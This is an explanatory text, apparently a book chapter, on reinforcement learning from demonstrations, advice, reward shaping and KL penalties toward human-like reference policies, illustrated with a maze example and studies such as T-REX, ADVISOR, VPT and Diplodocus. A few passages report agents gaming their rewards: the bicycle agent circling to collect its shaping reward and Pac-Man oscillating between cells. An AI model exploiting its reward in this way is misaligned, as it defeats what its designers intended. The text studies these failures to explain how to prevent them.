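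Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. The demonstrations for each game were 12 recordings of software agents at different stages of training, ranked by their true scores. The researchers hid the score on the screen so that the reward model couldn't read it. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration and 13 for a method that cloned the demonstrations. These T-REX results are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would have scored lower.

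In the eighth game, Hero, T-REX scored 0 although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. T-REX also had mixed results when it learned from recordings of human novices. It beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms Pacman, and it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had scored 2,600. Brown and colleagues note that the games it failed at involve navigating a maze and balancing several objectives. A reward inferred from a dozen recordings may be too crude for such games.

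The rankings do not have to be very accurate. When paid online workers compared the software agents' recordings in pairs, their majority choices agreed with the true scores 59 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, the game with the least accurate comparisons.

### Why distant strategies stay out of reach

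Averaging can only promote an action that the demonstrators already choose fairly often. If the demonstrators in the maze take the recommended turning three times in four, a clone that samples from their choices finds the exit worth 10 once in 1,024 runs, as rarely as the mildly advised agent did. A clone that always takes its most likely turning never finds it. Lowering the temperature removes both rare mistakes and rare discoveries, because the loss does not distinguish between them.

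Ranking has a different weakness, because it can reveal only the differences between the ranked demonstrations. If every demonstration in the maze ended at the exit worth 6, they would tie, and nothing in the ranking would point to the other exit. Where the demonstrations differ, the reward model can extrapolate the trend, but its predictions become less reliable as behaviour moves further from the demonstrations.

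Brown and colleagues saw this kind of progress in a simulation where a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah had to move forward as fast as possible. The worst set of demonstrations showed it crawling, and the best of those demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5. The T-REX agent used a similar but faster crawl and covered 46.9, nearly four times as far. An agent trained on the true reward covered 199.

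T-REX found one trick that was absent from its demonstrations. In Q\*bert, the agent learned to lure an enemy into jumping off the edge of the board, which it could repeat for points. It scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. The agent found the trick by trial and error. The reward model learned from the demonstrations predicted true scores poorly in this game, but the goal it provided happened to be good enough.

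### Teachers who see more than the learner

The learner often can't do what the demonstrator did, because the demonstrator acts on information that the learner doesn't have. Someone who knows that the keys are in the kitchen drawer will demonstrate the task by steering the robot straight to the drawer. The demonstration contains no searching, so a robot that doesn't know where the keys are has no example of how to look for them.

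In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs, Jain and colleagues use the term *imitation gap* for the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the learner's. They prove that a perfect imitator averages the teacher's action probabilities over all the situations that look the same to the learner. Averaging over chess players could remove errors, but averaging over situations mixes actions that are each right in a different situation, and the mixture may be right in none of them.

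They illustrate this with a corridor. The learner starts in the middle, the goal is at one end, and the learner can see only a short distance. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, so half of the demonstrations go left and half go right. The sensible policy for the learner is to pick an end, walk there, and turn round if the goal isn't there. But a learner that imitates the teacher chooses left or right at random on every step until an end comes into view. If the goal is ten steps away and the learner sees one step ahead, the sensible policy takes 19 steps on average and the imitator takes 91. The teacher never needed to search for the goal, so the learner can't learn to search by copying the teacher.

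DAgger does not solve this problem. The expert can label every state the learner reaches, but the labels still depend on information that only the expert can see.

In a second example, Poisoned Doors, the imitator does worse than if it had done nothing. One door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code the learner must discover. The other doors need no code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and the good door changes every time. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it. A learner that copies the teacher opens one of the uncoded doors at random, which gives an average return of −0.67 when there are four doors in total. Without the teacher's knowledge, the learner's best strategy is to learn the code and get the reward of 1.

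A common remedy is to begin with imitation and switch to reinforcement learning later. In Poisoned Doors this can be worse than skipping imitation, because the agent first has to unlearn the habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by luck. Weihs and colleagues' alternative, ADVISOR, decides separately for each state how much to imitate:

loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement learning loss

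w = e^(−αd)

To set w, ADVISOR trains a second policy purely by imitation, using only what the learner can see. The distance d measures how far this policy's action probabilities are from the teacher's, and α controls how sharply w falls as d grows. In the middle of the corridor, the second policy gives the teacher's step a probability of 0.5. With α at 5, w is then 1/32, so the learner relies almost entirely on reward. When the end of the corridor is in view and the second policy gives the teacher's step a probability of 0.99, w rises to 0.95 and the learner mostly imitates.

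Weihs and colleagues compared ADVISOR with imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone and fixed combinations of the two. In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR reached an average return of 1, while reinforcement learning alone got 0, the combinations got −0.17, and imitation methods, including DAgger, got −0.59. The researchers designed this task to expose the imitation gap, so a large difference was to be expected. In a gridworld where the agent had to cross rivers of lava, and where they had not deliberately impaired the teaching, imitation alone scored 0.88 out of 1, ADVISOR scored 0.96 and reinforcement learning alone scored 0.

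Two tests in realistic simulated buildings are more informative, because other researchers use them as standard tasks:

| Task and method | Success after 10% of training | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach a given position** | | |
| Reinforcement learning | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Imitation | 35.5% | 76.7% |
| Fixed mixture | 56.7% | 78.2% |
| ADVISOR | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| **Find a type of object** | | |
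| Reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 31.6% |
| Imitation | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| Fixed mixture | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 22.7% | 29.9% |

ADVISOR was clearly the best method for reaching a position. For finding an object, it was twice as successful as reinforcement learning early on, but reinforcement learning ended slightly ahead. ADVISOR still took somewhat more direct routes, so Weihs and colleagues can fairly claim an advantage in directness but not in final success rate. A teacher that already knows the way should be least useful to copy when the task is to search for an object, and imitation alone did very badly at this task.

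Weihs and colleagues also varied the size of the gap in a two-dimensional version of the corridor. Cloning worked almost perfectly when the teacher could see as far as the learner, and got much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further. But the widest gaps did not always produce the worst results. The teachers in the navigation tasks were mostly programs that computed shortest paths, so these experiments don't show how large the gap is with human teachers.

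ADVISOR measures whether the learner can predict the teacher, not whether the teacher is right. The adviser in the maze always recommends the same turns, so the second policy soon predicts them, w stays close to 1, and the learner imitates the adviser and reaches the exit worth 6.

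## When advice is too specific

The adviser in the maze prescribes all five turnings, although many other paths also lead out and one of them leads to something better.

Advice is *overspecific* when it fixes more of the behaviour than the goal requires, and so rules out other ways of reaching the goal. If the goal is to leave the maze, a list of five turns is overspecific because it allows one path and excludes 31 others that also lead out. The advice "Look for an exit" allows all 32 paths.

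### Specific, wrong and frequent advice

An agent that follows overly specific advice through a maze reaches an exit every time, so it has no failure to learn from. If the advice were wrong and one of the recommended turns ended at a wall, an agent that followed it would earn no reward and could learn from the failure.

Overspecific advice does harm only when it excludes a path better than the one it allows. If every exit were worth 6, the list of turnings would still exclude 31 good paths, but the agent would lose nothing by skipping those paths. Advice can also be too vague. In the version of the maze where 30 of the 32 paths end in a fall, "look for an exit" doesn't help.

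Frequent advice need not be specific, as the earlier comparison of signals showed, and rare advice can be very specific. If an adviser listed the five turns once, before the first run, an agent that remembered and followed them would never see the better exit.

Advice that is correct at each step can also keep a learner from finding a better plan. Suppose the adviser checks the recommended path by changing one turning at a time. Every change leads to the exit worth 6, so every recommended turning seems fine. But the only better path differs from the adviser's at every junction. An expert who learned by making small improvements to a working method could easily end up with a plan like this.

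### Advice that biases the choice of action

The simplest way for advice to hide the better exit is to make the agent unlikely to go there. Suppose the agent obeys with probability c at each junction and otherwise turns at random. Half of its random turnings agree with the advice anyway, so it takes the unrecommended turning with probability (1 − c)/2. The chance of doing so five times in a row is

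P(better exit) = ((1 − c)/2)⁵

With c at 0, this probability is 1 in 32. At 0.8 it is 1 in 100,000, and at 0.95 about 1 in 102 million. An agent running through the maze once a second would need 32 seconds on average in the first case, 28 hours in the second and more than three years in the third.

The result also depends on how much of the path the adviser prescribes. If the adviser recommends a turning at only k of the five junctions and the agent turns at random at the rest, it needs 32/(1 − c)ᵏ runs on average to find the better exit:

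| Advice | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Look for an exit" | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| A turning at one junction | 64 | 160 | 640 |
| Turnings at three junctions | 256 | 4,000 | 256,000 |
| Turnings at all five junctions | 1,024 | 100,000 | 102,400,000 |

An agent that nearly always follows advice about one junction finds the better exit sooner than an agent that follows a complete route half the time. A designer who worries that the agent will miss a better solution can therefore make it less obedient or ask the adviser to be less specific.

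Less obedience is a disadvantage when mistakes are dangerous. In the version with 30 falls, an agent with the complete route falls in about 12 per cent of runs when c is 0.95, and in about 76 per cent when c is 0.5.

Some designers deliberately make the agent follow all advice. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) describes a method in which an agent told to go right keeps going right for a set number of steps. The agent stores the advice for each state it passes through and follows it on every later visit until the person gives different advice. Reinforcement learning chooses the action only in states that no advice covers. This can make advice more specific than the person intended, since one "go right" may determine the agent's behaviour in several states indefinitely.

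Krening and Feigh accept that the resulting policy may earn slightly less reward than the best one. They argue that people often want an agent to do a task their way, and they report that agents that follow advice only some of the time frustrate their teachers by seeming to ignore them. This is a fair objection to treating every detailed instruction as a fault, because if the adviser cares how the task is done, the method is part of the goal and advice that specifies it is not too specific.

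### Advice that becomes reward

Adding advice to the reward can make an agent abandon the better exit even after finding it, as the earlier example with marks of +1 and −1 showed. Suppose instead that the agent earns a bonus b for each recommended turn and no penalty for other turns. The adviser's path returns 6 + 5b and the path to the better exit returns 10, so the worse exit becomes optimal once b exceeds 0.8.

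A bonus at a single junction does harm only if it exceeds 4, but bonuses at all five junctions do harm if each exceeds 0.8. To keep the bonus small enough to be safe, the designer would need to know how much better the other exit is, and the adviser doesn't know that exit exists.

In a well-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal point. The agent would otherwise have received a reward only on arrival, so they added one for cycling towards the goal, as Bignold, Cruz and colleagues recount in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (2021). In an early version, riding away from the goal carried no penalty, so the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the added reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer. Cycling towards the goal is good advice at any given moment, but the agent had found a way to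 keep earning the reward without arriving.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards without creating such problems. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can express how promising the state looks. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

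where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 1, the extra reward is simply the rise or fall in potential. The proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged takes four steps:

1. For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
2. The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens with every state in between. Only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains.
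3. If every final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀).
4. This amount depends only on where the run started. Every policy's expected return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

In the maze, suppose γ is 1 and the potential is twice the number of recommended turnings taken so far, except at the two exits, where it is 0. An agent that follows the advice gains 2 at each of the first four junctions, then loses 8 when the last turning takes it to an exit. The extra rewards cancel, and the run returns 6. On the way to the better exit, the potential never rises, and the run returns 10. The extra rewards also cancel on a path with two recommended turnings followed by three others, which gains 2 twice and loses 4 at the end.

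A nonzero potential at a final state can change which exit the agent prefers. If the designer forgot to change the potential of the adviser's exit from 10 to 0, the advised run would return 16, and the agent would again prefer the worse exit.

The same method stops the bicycle agent from gaining reward by riding in circles. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and γ is 1, riding 10 metres closer adds 10 to the reward and riding 10 metres away subtracts 10, so a full circle adds nothing. Ng and colleagues show that some well-known failures of added rewards happened because the rewards were not based on a potential.

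*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume something about the task. A flat bonus of 0.5 per recommended turning is not derived from a potential, but it happens to be safe in the maze because it brings the adviser's path to only 8.5. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

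### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the best, but not that the agent will find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given rewards based on a potential learns in the same way as an agent whose initial value estimates include that potential. For a broad class of policies, the two agents' behaviour is indistinguishable. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate, which the agent can correct only if it has the relevant experience.

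In the maze, the gain of 2 for each early recommended turning makes those turnings look attractive at first. Suppose the agent takes the best-looking turning nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. As long as the recommended turnings look best, it takes each of the others with probability 0.05 and reaches the better exit once in 3.2 million runs. The agent will eventually learn from experience not to overvalue the recommended turnings, but the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. A potential that favoured the unrecommended turnings would help the agent find the better exit sooner, but only someone who already suspected that such an exit existed would choose it.

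### Weighing advice by the teacher's reliability

*Policy shaping* avoids the reward altogether. It multiplies the adviser's action probabilities by the agent's own, as in the earlier example with the two turnings. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed a way to calculate the adviser's part from simple labels of "right" and "wrong". Their algorithm, called Advise, needs an estimate of C, the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, then, considered separately from the other actions,

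P(the action is best) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If a teacher is right 80 per cent of the time, one label of "right" gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right, and three such labels give about 0.98. If the teacher is right 55 per cent of the time, three labels give only 0.65. When C, the probability that a label is correct, is 0.5, the labels carry no information and the agent relies on its own experience.

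In their formula, Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that random noise sometimes corrupts the labels, so more labels bring the agent closer to the truth. The adviser in the maze makes no random errors. The labels all agree, so a designer who judged reliability by consistency would set C close to 1.

Checking the labels against the true best policy would not reveal much of a problem either. The maze has 31 decision points, counting each junction once for every way of arriving at it. At 26 of them, both turnings lead to an exit worth 6, so either choice is correct. The advice is wrong at the other five, which make up the path to the better exit. It is therefore right at 84 per cent of decision points, but an agent that follows it will miss the better exit.

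If C is 0.8 and every decision point has three labels favouring the recommended turning, an agent with no preference of its own takes the other turning one time in 65. It reaches the better exit about once in 1.2 billion runs. If it gets there, enough experience of the exit can still outweigh the labels.

In experiments with a simulated teacher, Advise performed well despite ordinary errors. Griffith and colleagues tested it on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger against three methods that convert labels into numbers. They scored the total reward over 300 games on a scale where an agent without a teacher gets 0. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the labels to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise was still best in Frogger, but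 in Pac-Man it scored 0.13, while a method that used the labels to bias the agent's choices scored 0.25.

Adding the labels to the reward sometimes made Pac-Man move back and forth between two neighbouring cells until the ghost came near, a small-scale version of the circling bicycle. Advise also kept its advantage in a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, where the other three methods had almost no effect. Those methods had settings that controlled how fast the teacher's influence faded, and the values from the small game were wrong for the large one.

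Advise tolerated a wrong estimate of C fairly well. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the advice, while an estimate of 1 sped up learning in both games. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can produce a worse final policy, particularly when labels are rare.

None of this tests overspecific advice. The algorithm assumes that the teacher has one best action in mind for each state, and the experimenters changed the games to match. Wherever several actions were equally good, they subtracted 10 points from all but one.

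### General advice in a Mario game

People don't naturally give advice as detailed as a list of turnings. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (2017), Krening, Harrison and colleagues asked five people to explain how to play a Mario game, in which a character runs and jumps through a level with enemies and chasms. None gave a number for a distance or a speed. Krening, Harrison and colleagues had already pointed out in *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a person will say to jump on an enemy, but won't specify how many frames to hold the jump key at a given distance.

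Their method, *object-focused advice*, links a type of object to an action, such as jumping right at an enemy. The agent applies the advice wherever it meets that object, but only a limited number of times for each relative position. With a limit of 25, for example, Mario would jump at the first 25 coins to his upper right and at the first 25 to his lower left. The agent updates its value estimates while following the advice, and once it reaches the limit, those estimates alone determine which action looks best. It also takes some random actions throughout.

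The agent can learn where a general rule applies. One agent advised to jump quickly to the right at Goombas, a common type of enemy, learned that this worked when the Goomba was a moderate distance to the right. Jumping was a mistake when Mario was directly underneath a Goomba, because he hit his head on it.

Krening and colleagues trained one agent on each person's advice and compared these agents with one that had no advice and one that had deliberately harmful advice that one of the researchers had written. After 400 trials, the agent with the best advice fell into about 16 per cent of the chasms it met. The agent with harmful advice had recovered from it by then and fell into 34 per cent, the same as the agent without advice.

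Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from than harmful advice. When a coin was to Mario's upper right, harmful advice soon led to negative value estimates, so many other actions looked better. Mediocre advice led to positive estimates that few actions could beat, so the agent took longer to find something better. The adviser's path in the maze has the same effect.

Object-focused advice is general about the situation but specific about the action, and asking people for a particular action didn't always bring out their best advice. When Krening and colleagues asked for one action per object, they got 27 usable pieces of advice, up from 19 in the free explanations. But almost all of it was to jump, and Mario eventually loses if he only jumps on the spot. The researchers blame the mental effort of fitting an answer to the required form. A written survey that listed the objects and actions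 produced more varied advice, and they used only the survey answers to train agents.

Warnings leave the agent more choices than advice does, because "don't walk into an enemy" excludes one action and permits the rest. In one comparison, adding warnings to one participant's advice about coins roughly doubled the agent's reward. Evidence from a single participant is weak, but it suggests that an adviser can help a good deal without choosing the agent's action.

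### Advice from people who aren't sure

An adviser can also leave room for exploration by admitting uncertainty. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) represent each piece of advice as three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They combine these numbers with the agent's initial action probabilities before training. The agent then learns from reward as usual.

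Suppose the agent can move in four directions, each with a probability of 0.25, and the adviser thinks that one of them leads into a hole. If the adviser is certain, the formula reduces the probability of that move to 0, but with any uncertainty the probability stays above 0. Before rescaling, it falls to 0.14 at an uncertainty of 0.5 and only to 0.21 at 0.8.

They tested this on a frozen lake of 12 by 12 cells, a fifth of them holes, where the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Over 10,000 attempts, an agent without advice reached the goal 607 times on average. Advice from a program or a person produced these averages:

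| Cells with advice | Certain | Uncertainty 0.4 | Uncertainty 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells (program) | 9,386 | 7,477 | 1,454 |
| Holes and goal, about 20% (program) | 9,444 | 4,218 | 878 |
| 10% (person) | 8,908 | 4,727 | 1,908 |
| 5% (person) | 7,576 | 1,718 | 629 |

Even fairly uncertain advice helped a lot, although the gain had almost disappeared in the last entry of the table. Advice about more cells mattered mainly when the adviser was unsure. When the adviser was certain, advice about only the holes and the goal did slightly better than advice about everything, and the agent also explored more of the lake. When the advice was less certain, the agent explored more with advice about everything. Dagenais and David read these differences in exploration from maps of the learned policies. In both cases the agents with advice explored more cells than the agent without it, probably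 because they survived longer.

The advice in this experiment described places rather than prescribing a route, and it was correct about the holes and the goal at every level of stated uncertainty. The adviser in the maze would need a different kind of uncertainty, about whether other exits exist, and might not have it.

### Experiments that vary specificity itself

Most of these experiments vary how accurate, certain or plentiful the advice is. Only one of them deliberately varies how many good routes the teacher accepts:

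| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Could advice hide a better route? |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | Accuracy and frequency of labels | No, the teacher labelled the best action in each state |
| Krening and colleagues | Quality of advice, and whether it included warnings | Possibly, but they didn't measure it |
| Dagenais and David | Certainty of advice and number of cells covered | Not tested, since the advice named no route |
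| Sahni and colleagues | Number of equally good routes the teacher approved | No, all the approved routes were optimal |

*Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, by Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test. It used policy shaping to train agents in small grid worlds, where reaching the goal earned 10 points and falling into a pit lost 10. The simulated teachers all had a 30 per cent chance of commenting on a move when they had feedback to give, but they approved different moves. An "all policy" teacher approved every move that was part of some best route. A "single policy" teacher approved one best move in each cell and criticised all others, including equally good ones. A "single path" teacher gave feedback only in cells along one route. An "adaptive" teacher began by approving every best move and increasingly favoured those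 the agent had already made most often.

Narrow feedback worked better than broad feedback in a world with two equally short routes, one of them lined with pits. Agents learned fastest from teachers who favoured the safe route, but even a single policy teacher who favoured the dangerous route beat the all policy teacher. The agent's average reward stayed measurably below the optimum until episode 109 with that teacher and until episode 177 with the all policy teacher. Sahni and colleagues conclude that narrow feedback helped mainly by limiting exploration, since the agent needed to learn only one route.

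The results changed with the task. In a larger world, 57 cells had two equally good moves, so there were 2⁵⁷ (about 144 quadrillion) optimal policies. Without pits along the routes, the all-policy teacher did slightly better than the rest. The single-path teacher was the slowest because an agent moving at random rarely stays on one particular path, so it received little feedback early on. With pits, teachers who favoured the safe side again did better.

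Broad feedback worked clearly better when the agent started each run in a random cell of the larger world with pits. The all-policy and adaptive teachers did best there because the agent had to know what to do everywhere. A teacher who favoured the dangerous side overtook one who favoured the safe side after about 15 episodes. The dangerous-side teacher's agent fell into pits more often at first, but it learned how to get past them.

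These experiments show that narrow advice can save time when exploring is dangerous and one route is enough. They don't show what happens when the teacher's route is good but another is better, because every approved route earned the same reward. The teachers also differed in more than specificity, since the single path teacher gave less feedback in total and the single policy teacher called some good moves bad. A direct test would need a task with a better route that the teacher doesn't know, and advice that differs only in how much of the route it specifies.

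Human teachers may be less narrow than simulated ones. In a Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues (2015), described by Sahni and colleagues, agents learned better from the feedback of 26 people than from a program that approved only the moves of one winning policy. This happened even though the people sometimes pressed the wrong button or looked away from the screen, while the program was almost always correct. People may have approved any strategy that looked good, but they may also have favoured strategies that were easier to learn, and the study could not separate these explanations. In another study, where a grid had two equally good routes, some participants encouraged the agent to learn both.

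## Penalties for departing from human-like behaviour

A designer can also use human behaviour to guide an agent without forbidding any action. The designer first trains a *reference policy*, usually by imitation, and then penalises the agent when its action probabilities differ from those of the reference policy. The agent can still do something that people rarely do if the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

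The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here y stands for anything the agent could do, such as one path through a maze or one complete answer to a question. The divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. A policy that always turns left has a divergence of 0.69 nats from a reference policy that turns left half the time, and 6.9 nats from one that turns left once in 1,000 times.

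The agent then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of each nat. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that this objective is the same in RLHF and RLVR apart from the source of the reward, and that the algorithms in use only approximate it. For language models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual calculation. The reward model scores the finished answer, while the penalty applies to every *token*, a word or part of a word. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.5, choosing that token costs 3.2β.

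### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution:

1. Let r(y) be the reward for y, and define a new policy π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z. The number Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over every possible y, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.
3. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).
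4. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is 0 only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

The optimum is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled.

In the maze with two exits, suppose the reference policy comes from the agent that obeys the adviser 80 per cent of the time and so finds the better exit once in 100,000 runs. The better exit is worth 4 more than the other, so the penalised optimum multiplies its odds by e^(4/β):

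| β | Odds multiplied by | Runs that end at the better exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 2,981 | 2.9% |
| About 0.35 | About 100,000 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 8.9 million | 98.9% |

The change is abrupt because always taking the path to the better exit gains 4 points but departs from human-like behaviour by 11.5 nats, which is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than about 0.35 points per nat. A designer who doesn't know that the better exit exists cannot calculate this threshold.

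If the reference policy gives a path zero probability, no value of the penalty coefficient β helps, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token some probability, but that the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. For example, a proof that needs ten unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100, has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰.

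The optimum also keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method in 20 per cent of its attempts and by an unfamiliar one in 0.001 per cent. A checking program gives both a reward of 1, so the familiar method stays 20,000 times as common at every β above 0. The penalised model solves the problem more often but hardly ever uses the unfamiliar method.

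### What training finds

*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that training can't calculate this optimum directly, because nobody can list every possible answer, so training has to rely on samples.

In the maze, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 takes the better exit almost every time. But training starts from the reference policy, and 8,000 runs sampled from that policy have only about an 8 per cent chance of including the better exit. A 50 per cent chance requires about 69,000 runs. Until the agent reaches that exit, every run returns 6 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Lowering β doesn't help the agent find the exit, because an agent that still behaves like the reference policy incurs no penalty. Once the agent has found the exit, a low β lets it keep going there.

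### Minecraft

In some tasks, an agent has almost no chance of earning a reward unless it behaves a little like a person. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. Collecting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row while facing a tree. An agent that had a 50% chance of attacking at each step would manage this about once in a billion billion attempts.

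Baker and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video, using a second model to infer which keys the players had pressed. They then trained the policy further with reinforcement learning in ten-minute games, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Skilled players usually need over 20 minutes to make one.

An agent that started from a random policy received almost no reward. The most successful agent had extra imitation training on videos of the early game, followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from the resulting policy, a technique also used to train the StarCraft program AlphaStar. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent, compared with 57 and 12 per cent for people given the same goal.

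Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 games and got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think it forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was learning the first ones. It had learned some of those later skills by imitation, but it couldn't get any reward for them until it had the materials. The penalty preserved them until then. The comparison uses only one run with the penalty and one without, and the run without it also used a lower learning rate because the standard rate worked even worse.

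Unlike the usual penalty, the one in this experiment had a weight that halved about every 1,400 rounds of training, so that the agent could eventually depart from human play wherever doing so increased its reward. A high weight had stopped the agent from optimising the reward, and a low one had failed to protect its skills.

Baker and colleagues also reversed the divergence to KL(π_ref ‖ π), called *forward KL*. It mainly penalises the agent for giving up things the reference policy often does, whereas the usual version, *reverse KL*, mainly penalises it for doing things the reference policy rarely does. In the maze, the best policy under forward KL at β = 1 takes the better exit in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 0.05 per cent under reverse KL. The best policy under forward KL would do so even if the reference policy never took that exit, although the agent would still have to find the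 exit during training.

### Diplomacy

When an agent acts alongside people, behaving in ways they expect can be useful in itself. For example, cars that learned to drive only among copies of themselves might all keep to the left, which would work until they met human drivers who keep to the right.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They all move at once and can order their armies to support another player's move, so winning almost always requires cooperation. Researchers often study the "no-press" version, in which players can communicate only through their moves.

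*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned without human games by playing against copies of itself, a method called *self-play*. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, a program trained on human data did very badly among six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did poorly among six programs trained on human data. DORA seems to have learned conventions that work well among its own copies but badly with other players.

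Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then added a KL penalty to self-play. Each simulated player maximised its expected score minus λ times the divergence from a policy that imitated people, where λ has the same role as β. The value of λ varied between players, so some stayed close to human play and others mostly tried to win. The resulting program, Diplodocus, learned to expect fairly human-like opponents but chose its own moves with a very small λ after the first turn, so it used human data more to predict the other players than to restrict its own play.

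The researchers compared programs that used human data in different ways. An equal share of the score would be about 14 per cent:

| Program | Use of human data in training | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for all players | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty, but very small for some players | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Learned to beat imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
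| DNVI | Started from imitation, with no penalty | 15% | Not tested |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

DNVI began with a human-like policy but performed only slightly better than DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues found that both programs moved away from human play during training, so a human-like starting point was not enough to keep DNVI's play human-like.

The scores among people come from a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. Each program played only 50 games, so its average has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly show that it is better than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much larger. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program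 was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

### A reference policy that is too sure of itself

The Minecraft agent had an enormous amount of human play to imitate, but a robot may have only a couple of dozen demonstrations. In situations they don't cover, its reference policy's predictions are mostly guesses.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that the penalty can then be strongest where the reference policy knows least. Many robot policies choose each movement from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The penalty includes the term

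(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where μ₀ and σ₀ belong to the reference policy. If the two means differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 when σ₀ is 0.5 but 50 when σ₀ is 0.05. A sensible reference policy would have a wide curve wherever it lacked demonstrations. The neural networks that Rudner and colleagues trained in the standard way had narrower curves there, so the agent paid heavily for departing from what was little more than a guess.

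One experiment tested the effect on a simulated hand that had to open a door, using 25 demonstrations. All the reference policies had the same means, which alone opened the door in about 80 per cent of attempts, and differed only in the spread of actions around those means. The trained agent succeeded in at most 20 per cent of attempts, and later got worse, when neural networks set the spread. It succeeded in nearly 100 per cent when the spread came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data.

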